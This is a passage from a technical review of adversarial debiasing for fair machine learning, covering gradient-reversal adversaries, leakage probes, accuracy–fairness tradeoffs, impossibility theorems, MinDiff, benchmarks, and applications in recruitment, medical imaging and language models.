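A probe on a gradient-negated model should match the data the adversary received. If the adversary trained only on high earners, the probe should train and test only on high earners too. A probe on everyone would predict gender better than chance even from a representation that held only true income, because income alone predicts gender in the Adult data with an AUC of 0.60 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking).

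### Whether leakage makes decisions unfair

In the method's defense, a prediction head may ignore information that h contains. Elazar and Goldberg's probe predicts the group from h correctly 56% of the time, which with two equal groups gives it a Parity Gap of 0.12. Another head built on the same h could therefore have a gap at least that large, though the sentiment head might have none.

Elazar and Goldberg also claim that on balanced data, zero leakage guarantees equalized odds as well as demographic parity. Their proof is valid for demographic parity but not for equalized odds. They show that the true and false positive rates have the same sum in both groups, then conclude that the rates themselves are equal. The earlier classifier, whose rates differ between groups but have equal sums, is a counterexample. Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023), writing about medical images, also distinguish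 independence in the whole population from independence among people with the same label, and ask whether models should have to hide demographic information at all.

The most direct evidence for the reply comes from Shen and colleagues, who compared eight ways of training text classifiers. On tweets, a probe recovered the author's dialect 78.8% of the time from an adversarially trained model. It recovered the dialect every time from a model that openly used dialect to correct its predictions, yet the two models had almost the same gap in true positive rates. Across all the methods, the correlation between how well a method hid the attribute and how equal its true positive rates were was 0.07 on the tweets and −0.22 on online biographies.

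These correlations are less decisive than they look. Shen and colleagues calculated them from 20,000 simulated results for each of five groups of methods, but the simulations were based on only five training runs per method. The researchers also compared different methods, some of which were not designed to hide the attribute, so the correlations don't show what happens when a developer strengthens one adversary. Finally, they correlated overall leakage with equality of true positive rates, but even zero leakage guarantees only demographic parity.

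In *Exploring How Fair Model Representations Relate to Fair Recommendations*, Vassøy, Kille and Langseth (2026) come closer to the comparison a developer needs by varying the strength of fairness training in recommender systems. They used film ratings from about 6,000 people and many artificial datasets. Training a model to hide age or gender made its recommendations more similar across groups, but a probe's score was a poor guide to which of several models treated the groups most alike. These results support the reply as a warning against judging decisions by leakage, but they don't imply that reducing leakage is useless.

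For a model with one fixed prediction head, the gap in predictions between groups measures its unfairness directly, and Kumar and colleagues recommend constraining those predictions instead of the representation. Leakage matters more when the head may change, as it did in the LAFTR experiments on new medical tasks. Belrose and colleagues found that changing the head can widen the gap even when the task stays the same. They removed linear information about gender from a language model's representation of biographies, which cut the typical gap in true positive rates between men and women from 0.198 to 0.084 when predicting professions. After they refitted the linear prediction head to the edited representation, accuracy rose from 77.3% to 78.1%, but the gap widened to 0.158.

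## What hiding the attribute costs when groups differ

If an encoder removed all information about gender from h, every model built on h would satisfy demographic parity. In the Adult data, 30.6% of men and 10.9% of women are high earners, so a model that predicts high earnings at the same rate for both genders must misclassify some high-earning men, some low-earning women, or both.

### A floor under the two groups' errors

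Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved how much error demographic parity requires. If e_z is the share of group z that the model gets wrong and q_z is the group's base rate, then

e_1 + e_0 ≥ |q_1 − q_0|

The proof takes three steps:

1. A group's rate of positive predictions equals its base rate, minus the share of the group who are false negatives, plus the share who are false positives.
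2. The rate of positive predictions can therefore differ from the base rate by at most those two shares added together, which is the group's error rate.
3. Under demographic parity, both groups have the same rate of positive predictions, p. The distance from q_1 to q_0 is at most the distance from q_1 to p plus the distance from p to q_0, and by step 2 these are at most e_1 and e_0.

On the Adult counts, the two error rates must add up to at least 0.196, so at least one gender has an error rate of 0.098 or more. The bound ignores the size of the groups, so overall accuracy depends on who bears the errors. A model that knew everyone's income and made only the mistakes that parity requires could choose among these options, for example:

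| Positive rate for both genders | High-earning men overlooked | Low-earning women mistaken for high earners | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30.6% (men's base rate) | 0 | 2,114 | 93.5% |
| 24.1% (the 2017 threshold rule) | 1,415 | 1,415 | 91.3% |
| 10.9% (women's base rate) | 4,277 | 0 | 86.9% |

The first option is the most accurate because women are the smaller group, but it gets 22% of low-earning women wrong.

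All three accuracies are higher than the 82.3% that Beutel and colleagues reported without an adversary. In the reconstruction of that baseline, the two error rates add up to about 0.31, well above the floor. The theorem therefore rules out a perfect model but does not determine how much accuracy an ordinary model must lose, because an ordinary model could in principle reach parity by making different mistakes rather than more mistakes.

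### What the experiments show

Zhao and Gordon measured how hiding the attribute affects error on their own version of the Adult data, where the groups' base rates differ by 0.197. Their network had three hidden layers, and the adversary, which had one hidden layer, took the output of the last of these as its input. The floor in the table comes from a more general form of their theorem, which subtracts the model's Parity Gap from the difference in base rates.

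| λ | Overall error | Sum of error rates | Floor | Difference in error rates | Parity Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.157 | 0.275 | 0.008 | 0.115 | 0.189 |
| 0.1 | 0.159 | 0.278 | 0.007 | 0.116 | 0.190 |
| 1 | 0.162 | 0.286 | 0.084 | 0.106 | 0.113 |
| 5 | 0.166 | 0.295 | 0.165 | 0.106 | 0.032 |
| 50 | 0.201 | 0.360 | 0.169 | 0.112 | 0.028 |

At λ = 5, the Parity Gap had fallen by five-sixths and accuracy by less than one percentage point. Raising λ to 50 lowered accuracy by another 3.5 points and narrowed the gap by only 0.004. Zhao and Gordon read the rising errors as confirmation of their theory, but the actual sum of the errors was never close to the theory's lower bound. Between the first row and λ = 5, the bound rose by 0.157 while the sum rose by 0.020.

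If the representation still reveals something about the attribute, another form of the theorem sets the floor at the difference in base rates minus the best possible adversary's score, on LAFTR's scale from 0 (guessing) to 1 (perfect identification). On the Adult counts, an h that contained only true income would give that adversary a score of 0.196, which equals the difference in base rates, so the floor would be 0. The loss of accuracy therefore comes from hiding the part of gender that income itself reveals.

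### Equal error rates

Zhao and Gordon also have a positive result, about accuracy parity, which requires both groups to have the same error rate. They prove that the difference between the two error rates is at most the sum of three quantities:

- the errors that even the best possible rule for each group would make, added over the two groups
- the distance between the two groups' distributions of inputs
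- how often the best rule for one group disagrees with the best rule for the other.

For a prediction head, the input is h, so hiding gender in h reduces the second quantity to 0.

This guarantee is weak when base rates differ. If h has the same distribution for men and women, the difference in base rates can come only from unavoidable errors or from different best rules, so the other two quantities must add up to at least that difference. On these data, the theorem's upper limit on the difference in error rates would then be at least 0.197, but the difference was only 0.115 without an adversary. In the experiment, it fell to 0.106 and then rose to 0.112.

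### Why equality of opportunity escapes the floor

A perfect classifier satisfies equality of opportunity whatever the base rates, so a difference in base rates does not impose a minimum error rate. Requiring equality of opportunity can still reduce accuracy if the inputs are less informative about one group than about the other, as with the credit scores that Hardt and colleagues studied.

Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, compared representations trained to hide the sensitive attribute in the whole population with representations trained to hide it among people with the same label. They trained both with fair normalizing flows, a method without an adversary, because it removed the attribute more reliably than the alternatives. To widen the difference in base rates, they also deleted half of the positive examples from the group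 with the lower rate. The table reports accuracy as AUC.

| Data | AUC: ordinary | AUC: hidden overall | AUC: hidden within labels | Equalized-odds gap: ordinary | Gap: hidden overall | Gap: hidden within labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Dutch census | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Communities and crime | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
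| Taiwanese credit | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| COMPAS | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| X-rays, fluid in the lungs | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| X-rays, enlarged heart | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

On the first five datasets, hiding the attribute overall cost between 0.07 and 0.19, and hiding it within labels cost at most 0.03. Hiding it overall also made the equalized-odds gap worse on four of the five. (The one failure of hiding within labels, on the crime data, involved a subgroup with fewer than 80 records.)

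On the X-rays, hiding the attribute overall barely reduced performance and even narrowed the equalized-odds gap. But probes could still predict the attribute with an AUC of 0.62 to 0.64, down from 0.98. Parikh and colleagues suspect that many earlier fair-representation methods succeeded because they removed some excess information about the group but left the rest.

### What the hidden layer loses beyond the prediction

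A flexible enough encoder can meet the stronger condition that Beutel and colleagues place on h without making any decision less accurate, but it loses all the other information that h could have contained.

Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023) give disease severity as an example in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* Suppose 80% of the sick patients in one group have a severe form, compared with 20% in the other. A model that flags every sick patient satisfies equality of opportunity. But if h records severity and the groups are equal in size, an adversary trained on sick patients can guess the group correctly 80% of the time. The reversed gradient therefore pushes the encoder to make h less informative about severity. A doctor could then no longer use the model's score to decide whom to treat first.

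The encoder could keep some information about severity by coding mild cases in one group as severe, but the same h would then mean different things in the two groups. Petersen and colleagues point out that matching the groups this way can require treating similar patients differently. An encoder without a gender column would have to infer gender from other inputs to hide it.

Hiding the attribute also distorts the predicted probabilities. A score is calibrated if, among people to whom it assigns a 30% chance, 30% turn out to be positive. Suppose h hides gender within each label, and one value of h is five times as common among high earners as among low earners. On the Adult base rates, 69% of the men with that value are high earners, but only 38% of the women, because fewer women are high earners overall. The prediction head receives only h, so it must give them all the same probability,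 which is wrong for at least one gender. Parikh and colleagues note that equal error rates at a single threshold don't necessarily conflict with calibration. A developer who needs calibrated probabilities therefore has a good reason to constrain the decisions instead of h.

### Guarantees that no representation can give

People usually accept these losses because a fair h should make every later use of it fair. Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021), in *Impossibility results for fair representations*, ask whether h can guarantee fairness even when a malicious user can build any classifier on it, and they call the pursuit of that guarantee "basically a futile effort".

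Hiding the attribute can't guarantee parity if the population may change. If a classifier gives some people a positive prediction and others a negative one, then some people in one group get one prediction and some in the other group get the opposite. In a population made up of just those people, half from each group, the Parity Gap is 1. Lechner and colleagues prove a similar result for equalized odds that applies to every classifier except constant ones and those that are always right or always wrong.

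These populations are extreme, and the proofs don't show how much a modest change would reduce fairness. When Parikh and colleagues changed only the base rates, the Parity Gap rose from 0.02 to 0.19 for models that hid the attribute overall. For models that hid it within labels, the equalized-odds gap stayed small, going from 0.05 to 0.03.

The main theorem keeps the population fixed and varies the task. Suppose h allows perfect predictions of both income and home ownership, and every classifier on h satisfies equalized odds for both tasks. A malicious user could submit the income predictions as answers to the ownership task. For these to satisfy equalized odds, home owners of both genders must be high earners at the same rate, and so must people who don't own a home. Submitting ownership predictions for the income task gives two more equalities. Together, the four rates fix what share of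 each gender falls into each combination of income and ownership, so men and women must have the same base rates for both tasks. If the base rates differ for even one task, no such h exists. (The proof overlooks an exception, a pair of tasks whose answers are exactly opposite.)

A fairness guarantee can also fail when a user adds data. Lechner and colleagues construct a representation and an extra feature that are each fair alone but completely unfair in combination. For instance, the representation could be a coin toss, and the extra feature could record whether the toss matches the person's gender (coded as heads or tails). Each is independent of gender, but anyone who has both can work out the person's gender.

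A designer who knows the population can still achieve demographic parity for every classifier on h, provided the population stays the same. Equalized odds also requires labels for the particular task, and Lechner and colleagues list the 2017 method among those that use such labels. A representation can also allow a fair and accurate classifier without ensuring that every user chooses it. The theorem on two tasks rules out only the combination of perfect accuracy and a complete guarantee, so it is compatible with LAFTR's smaller gaps on new medical tasks. The 2017 method is therefore justified when one team uses it for one task and checks it as the population changes, but it doesn't certify that h will be fair wherever it is reused.

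### When the attribute carries legitimate signal

Hiding an attribute can also remove information needed for a good decision. Franco, Mahlow and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to gradient reversal in *Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. In their chest X-ray data, 28.5% of patients aged up to 40 had pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), compared with 38.4% of those aged 41 to 60 and 45.6% of older patients. The rate rises with age because heart disease, kidney disease and cancer are more common in old age. Training against an adversary that predicts age penalises the model for encoding this medical information, just as it does for encoding a spurious shortcut.

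Their experiments support the objection less clearly. They added gradient reversal to four kinds of classifier, two of them simulated quantum models. On the X-rays, the AUC changed by 0.000, −0.021, −0.005 and +0.030, which is no more than the variation between training runs. The largest loss, 0.042, came on photographs of skin lesions, where the share of malignant cases differed much less between groups. That model had the smallest gap between groups of any in the skin-lesion experiment, so ranking the models by gap alone would have put it first. But the weight on the adversary never exceeded 0.15, and a higher weight might have removed more of the useful signal.

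*Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (2026) gives similar evidence that partial hiding can do little harm to performance. Its method, which separates disease features from demographic ones, substantially reduced disparities between groups and largely preserved diagnostic performance. Probes still predicted the three demographic attributes with accuracies of 69%, 83% and 59%. Parikh and colleagues recommend this kind of compromise, limiting demographic information to what accurate and fair prediction needs rather than trying to remove it all.

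Raj, Prateek and colleagues (2026), in *When Popularity Fails*, make the same objection for recommender systems, where age or gender may correlate with real differences in taste. To address this, they show the gradient-reversed adversary whether the user chose the item. The adversary still penalises any link between group and taste that the recorded choice does not explain, so their claim that the method guarantees the safety of genuine preference signals is too strong. Accuracy also fell as they raised the adversarial weight.

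Restricting S to one label offers a similar defence of the 2017 method. If S contains only patients with pleural effusion, hiding age within S does not conflict with giving the true diagnosis, so the model can still flag 28.5% of younger patients and 45.6% of older ones. The results for hiding the attribute within each label suggest that this freedom matters a lot, and an S with one label requires hiding it within only one of the two labels.

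The defence works only as far as the image reveals the disease. Suppose an X-ray shows a faint shadow that is twice as common in patients with an effusion as in those without. Given the base rates, the chance of an effusion is 44% for a patient aged up to 40 and 63% for one over 60, so a doctor might reasonably treat them differently. A model that used age this way would recognise more of the older patients' effusions, but an adversary trained on patients with effusions would discourage this. Training the adversary only on healthy patients would preserve differences in severity among the sick, but it would equalise false alarms instead of missed diagnoses and still discourage the use of age in doubtful cases.

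## How the method has performed in use and against alternatives

Most of the workshop paper's authors later reported a test on a working Google product in *Putting Fairness Principles into Practice* (Beutel, Chen and colleagues, 2019). The product uses a classifier to predict whether an item breaks its rules, and takes action against the item when the score passes a threshold, so a false positive harms a user who did nothing wrong. The paper names neither the product nor the groups of users it compares.

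### A classifier that enforces product rules

The conditions were close to those the 2017 paper addresses. Several people rated each item in a small sample on a scale from 0 to 1, and their average rating was the target label. A few users volunteered their demographic details, which the developers could use for training and testing but not as a model input, because most users never provided them. Volunteers may have differed from other users in ways that distorted both the adversary's dataset S and the test.

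In this setting Y = 1 means that an item breaks the rules. Beutel and colleagues report the false positive rate for a group divided by the rate for everyone outside it, so a ratio of 1 means equal treatment. They changed the model in stages, training each version ten times and averaging the results:

| Model | Ratio, Group 1 | Ratio, Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 2.62 | 1.76 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 1.44 | 1.25 |
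| The network with an adversary for Group 1 | 1.04 | – |
| The network with a correlation penalty for Group 1 | 1.05 | 1.31 |
| The network with a correlation penalty for each group | – | 1.11 |

The adversary received the last hidden layer and trained only on items that followed the rules, as Beutel et al. (2017) recommend for equalising false positives. It nearly closed the gap for Group 1, and that group's false positive rate also fell, so the gap did not narrow just because other users fared worse. But replacing the linear model with the larger one had already removed almost three-quarters of the excess over 1. A team that went straight from the linear model to an adversarial network would have credited the adversary with the whole reduction.

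Results were weaker for Group 2. Moving to the larger network narrowed the gap between Group 2 and everyone else but raised the false positive rate for both. The two penalties brought Group 2's ratio down to 1.11 without lowering its false positive rate. The paper gives no results for an adversary on Group 2, and its figures for that group are slightly inconsistent, since it gives the ratio before the Group 1 penalty as 1.37 in one place and the network's ratio as 1.25 in another. It also omits overall accuracy and the share of violations that each model missed, so readers can't tell whether the improvement made either worse.

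The paper gives a second set of ratios for the original linear model, 5.3 for Group 1 and 2.18 for Group 2, but doesn't explain how they differ from the other set, 2.62 and 1.76. The higher figures come from a test set in which items were sampled in proportion to their use. The lower ones may come from the paper's new metric, which adjusts for the difficulty of the items. That would fit the paper's remark that difficulty explains part of the gap, but the paper doesn't confirm that the lower figures come from this metric.

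### Comparing items of similar difficulty

Beutel and colleagues noticed that items from the affected group more often had ratings just below the threshold. Human raters were unsure about these items, so a model would probably make more mistakes on them whoever had posted them. An Equality Gap therefore reflects both this difference in difficulty and any difference in how the model treats comparable items.

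Their metric, conditional equality, separates the two. If C is some feature of the item, such as its average human rating, and the weights p_c add up to 1, the gap is:

Σ p_c × [P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = 1, Y = 0, C = c) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = 0, Y = 0, C = c)]

where the sum runs over the values c of the feature. The bracket is the difference in false positive rates among items with the same value of C.

Suppose that all the items below follow the rules, and that raters found some of them clear and others borderline. The figures are invented.

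| | Clear items | Borderline items | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the group's items | 20% | 80% | 100% |
| Share of everyone else's items | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| Wrongly flagged, the group | 1% | 15% | 12.2% |
| Wrongly flagged, everyone else | 1% | 10% | 2.8% |

The ordinary gap is 9.4 percentage points, and the ratio is 4.4. The gap is 0 among clear items and 5 points among borderline items. Weighting these equally gives a conditional gap of 2.5 points. Weighting them by the group's own mix gives 4 points, because most of the group's items are borderline. With that mix, everyone else's false positive rate would be 8.2%, so the ratio falls from 4.4 to 1.5. Conditioning can therefore easily produce a drop from 5.3 to 2.62 without any change to the model.

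The developer still has to choose C, and the choice is partly a moral one. If C is what people use the product for, the metric allows the model to make more mistakes on one kind of use, as long as it does so for every group. A group that prefers that use then bears more of the mistakes, but the metric shows no gap. Conditioning on the human rating avoids this but depends on the raters. If they hesitate over harmless items because they don't know a group's dialect, the metric treats those items as difficult. Beutel and colleagues assume that the raters are unbiased and say that this assumption needs more research. They also don't specify how to choose the weights. The formula adds signed differences, whereas the 2017 gaps were absolute values, so a disadvantage among clear items can cancel an advantage among borderline ones.

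Training an adversary on all rule-following items does not push the model toward conditional equality. Suppose the model in the example wrongly flagged 10% of borderline items from everyone. The conditional gap would be 0, but the overall rates would still be 8.2% for the group and 2.8% for everyone else, and the adversary could use that difference to predict the group. To remove the difference without changing everyone else's results, the model would have to flag only about 3% of the group's borderline items. A developer who wants conditional equality could give the adversary the rating as well as h, just as a developer who wants equalized odds gives it the true label.

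### A penalty instead of an adversary

Beutel and colleagues found the adversary effective but sometimes unstable and hard to train well, which fits the circling and divergence that the theory of minimax games predicts. They wanted something that product engineers could maintain, and replaced the adversary with a penalty. The model minimises

L_Y + λ × |correlation between the prediction and Z|

where the correlation covers only the rule-following items in the current batch. There is no second network and no game, so ordinary training applies. The penalty gave almost the same ratio as the adversary, 1.05 against 1.04, and trained more steadily. (The paper prints the covariance inside the correlation as a product of two sums. It should be a sum of products.)

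When Z has two values, the correlation is 0 exactly when the two groups' average scores are equal. Because the correlation is divided by the standard deviations, the model can't lower the penalty just by squeezing all the scores together. But equal averages don't guarantee equal false positive rates. If every woman scores 0.3, while half the men score 0.1 and half score 0.5, the averages match, but a threshold of 0.4 flags half the men and no women. Beutel and colleagues acknowledge that minimising the correlation doesn't provably minimise the unfairness, but they defend the penalty by pointing to its results.

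MinDiff, the successor to this penalty, compares whole distributions. Prost, Qian and colleagues introduced it in *Toward a better trade-off between performance and fairness with kernel-based distribution matching* (2019), and three of the four people who wrote the 2017 paper worked on it. *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime* (2022) gives the training objective as the label loss plus λ times a distance between the two groups' scores among people with Y = 1, which targets equality of opportunity for the positive class.

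The distance, called maximum mean discrepancy, is calculated from the similarity between pairs of scores. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) follows the original in measuring similarity as exp(−d²/0.01), where d is the difference between the scores. Identical scores have a similarity of 1, scores 0.1 apart have 0.37, and scores 0.2 apart have 0.02. The squared distance is the average similarity within one group, plus the average within the other, minus twice the average between the groups. In the example with equal averages, the average similarity is 1 among the women, 0.5 among the men and 0.02 between the groups, so the squared distance is about 1.46. It would be 0 if the groups had the same distribution of scores, so MinDiff detects the difference that the correlation penalty misses.

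Prost and colleagues compared several penalties on an academic dataset, then applied the kernel-based one to two large industrial systems, where they report improvements. Within about two years of proposing the adversary, much of the same team had moved to methods without one. MinDiff was still in use in 2025, when *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* used its own implementation. That version matches each group to the overall distribution when there are more than two groups, and matches the scores within every label to aim for equalized odds.

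Penalties on the prediction can also fail when a network is large enough to fit every training label exactly. All the training examples with Y = 1 then have the same score, whatever their group, so the penalty is 0 even if the model makes more mistakes on one group's new examples. A hidden-layer adversary might still be able to predict the group, because two people with the same score can have different values of h.

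### Toolkits and benchmarks

Developers who try adversarial debiasing today will probably start with a toolkit, and are unlikely to get the 2017 method. The two best-known open-source packages, AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn, both implement Zhang and colleagues' version, in which the adversary receives the prediction. To use the 2017 method, developers have to write the gradient reversal layer on h themselves, which takes only a few lines of code.

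Published accuracy figures are a poor guide to which method is best. On the Adult data, accuracies reported in earlier papers differ by as much as 0.17, partly because researchers cleaned and split the data differently. Han, Chi and colleagues (2023) therefore compared the main methods under the same conditions in *FFB* (Fair Fairness Benchmark), training 45,079 models on 14 tabular and photographic datasets. All the methods are applied during training, and the benchmark groups them into penalties on the fairness gap itself, penalties on statistical dependence, and adversaries. The adversarial methods used gradient reversal, which the researchers chose because it made training more stable.

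The best compromise between accuracy and fairness came from HSIC (the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion), a dependence penalty that had rarely served as a baseline. Like MinDiff, it compares examples with a similarity function. For most methods, raising the fairness weight λ predictably improved fairness and reduced accuracy, but the benchmark lists adversarial debiasing as the exception. That may matter more to a developer than the ranking, because a method whose λ has unpredictable effects needs many more training runs to tune.

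Results on some of the usual test datasets vary too much between random splits to compare methods. Over ten splits of the German credit data, an ordinary model's Parity Gap between men and women averaged 7.4 percentage points with a standard deviation of 4.4, so a method could appear to fix the problem by luck. The benchmark recommends against that dataset and accepts Adult, where the Parity Gap averaged 16.7 points with a standard deviation of 0.7. Even on Adult, the gap in true positive rates varied more, averaging 7.9 points with a standard deviation of 2.9.

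Zhang and colleagues' version ranked well in Simson and colleagues' more recent benchmark. This doesn't directly contradict Han and colleagues' results, because the two benchmarks tested different adversaries, data and competing methods. In both, the adversarial method's performance was hard to predict.

### Scoring job applicants

The method suits recruitment because a CV contains free text, and nobody can remove gender from free text completely. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, used 24,000 synthetic CVs, each with a short biography. Each applicant has two scores, one fair and one biased by gender. The researchers trained only on the biased scores, because a real company would have no fair ones, and kept the fair scores for testing.

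The researchers used nine existing language models to turn the biographies into lists of numbers, then trained networks on these lists with and without a gradient-reversed adversary. They did this for both the original biographies and versions without names, pronouns and titles. Removing those words lowered a classifier's accuracy in identifying an applicant's gender from 97–99% to 75–80%, still far above the 50% expected from guessing.

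The table averages their results over the nine language models. The ratio compares the number of applicants of the less common gender with the number of the more common one among the model's top 100. Recall is the share of the truly best 100 applicants whom the model placed in its top 100.

| Biographies | Adversary | Ratio in top 100 | Average recall | Gap in recall, men and women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
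| Original | No | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Original | Yes | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| Words removed | No | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.16 |
| Words removed | Yes | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.19 |

On the original biographies, the adversary improved fairness with every language model and also helped find more of the best applicants. With RoBERTa, for example, the network without an adversary found 44 of the 49 best men but only 18 of the 51 best women. With the adversary, it found the same number of men and 35 of the women. Improving fairness usually reduces accuracy, but here both improved because the training scores were biased against women, and the adversary kept the network from learning that bias by removing information about gender.

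Simply deleting the words worked better than using the adversary, giving a more balanced top 100 and about half the gap in recall. With an adversary added after the deletion, the models found a few more good applicants on average, but the gap in recall narrowed for five of the language models and widened for the other four. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys conclude that the adversary complements deleting words but doesn't replace it.

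The comparison is rougher than the table suggests. One woman more or fewer in the top 100 changes women's recall by two percentage points. The researchers chose the settings of every model partly for fairness, even those without an adversary. They also allowed a larger departure from the biased scores for the original biographies (30%) than for the edited ones (10%). Real CVs contain messier clues to gender than synthetic ones do, so deleting a list of words may remove fewer of those clues.

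### When one group's labels are worse

The adversarial method did not always have an advantage when labels were biased. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) studied models that outline an object in an image by marking each pixel as inside or outside it. The people who draw the training outlines may do so less carefully for some groups. To imitate this, the researchers shrank the outlines for half of the women in a set of 30,000 photographs of faces, leaving the men's unchanged. They also used photographs of skin lesions that several people had outlined, and assigned the looser outlines to half of the patients with darker skin.

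The adversary was connected to the encoder's last layer through a gradient reversal layer and trained to predict the group. The scores below are the percentage overlap between the predicted and reference outlines, and gaps between groups are in percentage points.

| Method | Faces: overlap | Faces: gap | Skin lesions: overlap | Skin lesions: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.1 | 5.5 | 81.7 | 19.6 |
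| Adversary with gradient reversal | 92.4 | 6.7 | 80.3 | 13.9 |
| Matching hidden features with a kernel | 92.8 | 6.3 | 80.0 | 13.0 |
| Demographic parity penalty | 93.0 | 5.6 | 79.6 | 13.6 |
| Drawing every outline in one group's style | 96.8 | 0.5 | 85.8 | 6.7 |

On faces, the adversary made the model less accurate and less fair. When the researchers shrank the outlines of all the women, the adversary left the gap unchanged, at 12.2 points on a related measure of overlap. On skin lesions, it narrowed the gap by almost a third, about as much as the penalties did, but the model lost some accuracy. That dataset has no single correct outline, so the scores are less certain. The researchers also tested images of cells, but the paper's tables are inconsistent on whether the adversary narrowed or slightly widened the gap.

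The network's design may explain part of the failure. The models were U-Nets, which send features from the encoder's early layers straight to the part that draws the outline. The adversary received only an average of the last layer's features. The argument in Beutel et al. (2017) holds only if the prediction depends on h alone, but in a U-Net a lot of information reaches the prediction without passing through h.

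Hiding gender would not have been enough to correct the outlines drawn around people in photographs. A model that can't identify women would learn to draw everyone's outline slightly too small, which is wrong for both men and women. In recruitment, the same approach spreads the unfair penalty evenly over all applicants, so their ranking comes out right.

The method in the last row uses the group instead of hiding it. During training, the network adjusts its features according to the group, and so learns each group's style of outline separately. In use, it applies the better-labelled group's adjustment to everybody, so it doesn't need a new person's group label. The method depends on someone picking the right reference group. When the software picked the group automatically from the training loss, the gap on faces fell only to 4.2.

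In this experiment, a company with only the flawed outlines would have wrongly concluded that the successful method slightly widened the gap on faces, from 11.5 to 12.0. The gap seemed to grow because the method's better outlines for women did not match the shrunken ones. Parikh and colleagues warn that trying to close a gap measured this way could increase the bias.

### Explanations, X-rays and treatments

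Talukdar and colleagues instead aimed to make the explanations of their hate-speech classifier's decisions equally good for every group. Annotators had marked the words that made a post hateful. The researchers scored from 0 to 1 how well these matched the words that most influenced the classifier, then took the difference between the best and worst scores among eight target groups.

One experiment tests the adversary's effect separately. Adding it to an ordinary classifier cut the difference from 0.058 to 0.036 and raised accuracy from 74.8% to 75.9%. Training the classifier to predict the marked words instead cut the difference only to 0.052, although it improved the explanations more overall. Using both gave a difference of 0.030 and an accuracy of 76.3%. The gain in accuracy is hard to interpret because the paper elsewhere gives the ordinary classifier an accuracy of 69.2%, and this unexplained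 discrepancy is much larger than any gain from the adversary. Equally good explanations also do not imply equal error rates, which the 2017 metrics measure.

Other recent systems combine gradient reversal with other techniques, and its own contribution is unclear. In *Stride-Net*, Rashid, Imam and colleagues (2026) combined it with a mask that selects parts of a chest X-ray and a procedure that matches image features to disease names. They measured fairness as the lowest true positive rate of any racial group divided by the highest, averaged over the possible labels. On one large collection, this ratio rose from 0.77 for an ordinary network to 0.87, while accuracy rose from 77.2% to 80.5%. Matching disease names accounts for 0.01 of the improvement in fairness. The rest comes from the mask and the adversary, whose effects can't be separated because the researchers added them together.

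The published objective is also puzzling because, besides the adversary, it includes a classifier that learns to predict race from the same representation without gradient reversal, which would ordinarily train the encoder to reveal race. The gains were also much smaller for combinations of race and gender on the second collection, where the ratio rose only from 0.43 to 0.47.

Chen and colleagues combined an adversary with a penalty in a method for assigning treatments and marketing offers. They measured how differently two groups of customers were assigned to three marketing strategies, on a scale from 0 (identically) to 1 (with no overlap). A standard method scored 0.50, and removing the sensitive attribute from its inputs lowered this only to 0.48. The combined method scored 0.05, and 18.3% of customers would have visited the company's website under it, compared with 18.4% under the standard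 method.

An earlier adversarial method, which first learns a fair representation and then chooses treatments from it, did slightly better on the marketing data, scoring 0.03. The combined method was fairer on two sets of hospital records, scoring 0.01 and 0.04 against the earlier method's 0.03 and 0.06. Both did far better than deleting the attribute on the marketing data, which strongly supports intervening during training there. The choice between the two adversarial designs is much less clear.

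### Large language models

Gradient negation requires training the encoder. Retraining a large language model is expensive, and most organisations that use one did not build it. Karvonen and Marks (2025) pursue the same aim without changing the model's parameters. They remove information about race and gender from the numbers the model computes as it runs.

The technique uses a direction in h, a weighted sum of its numbers, whose value differs clearly between, say, male and female applicants. Setting that sum to the same value for everyone removes the difference and leaves the other directions unchanged. Like other linear erasure methods, it needs labelled examples but no adversary, and it can leave nonlinear traces of gender that later layers of the model might use.

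Editing h also requires access to it, which companies with closed models don't usually give their customers. Customers without access can work only with the model's outputs. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* does this, applying existing fairness methods, including MinDiff, to closed language models that have already been trained.
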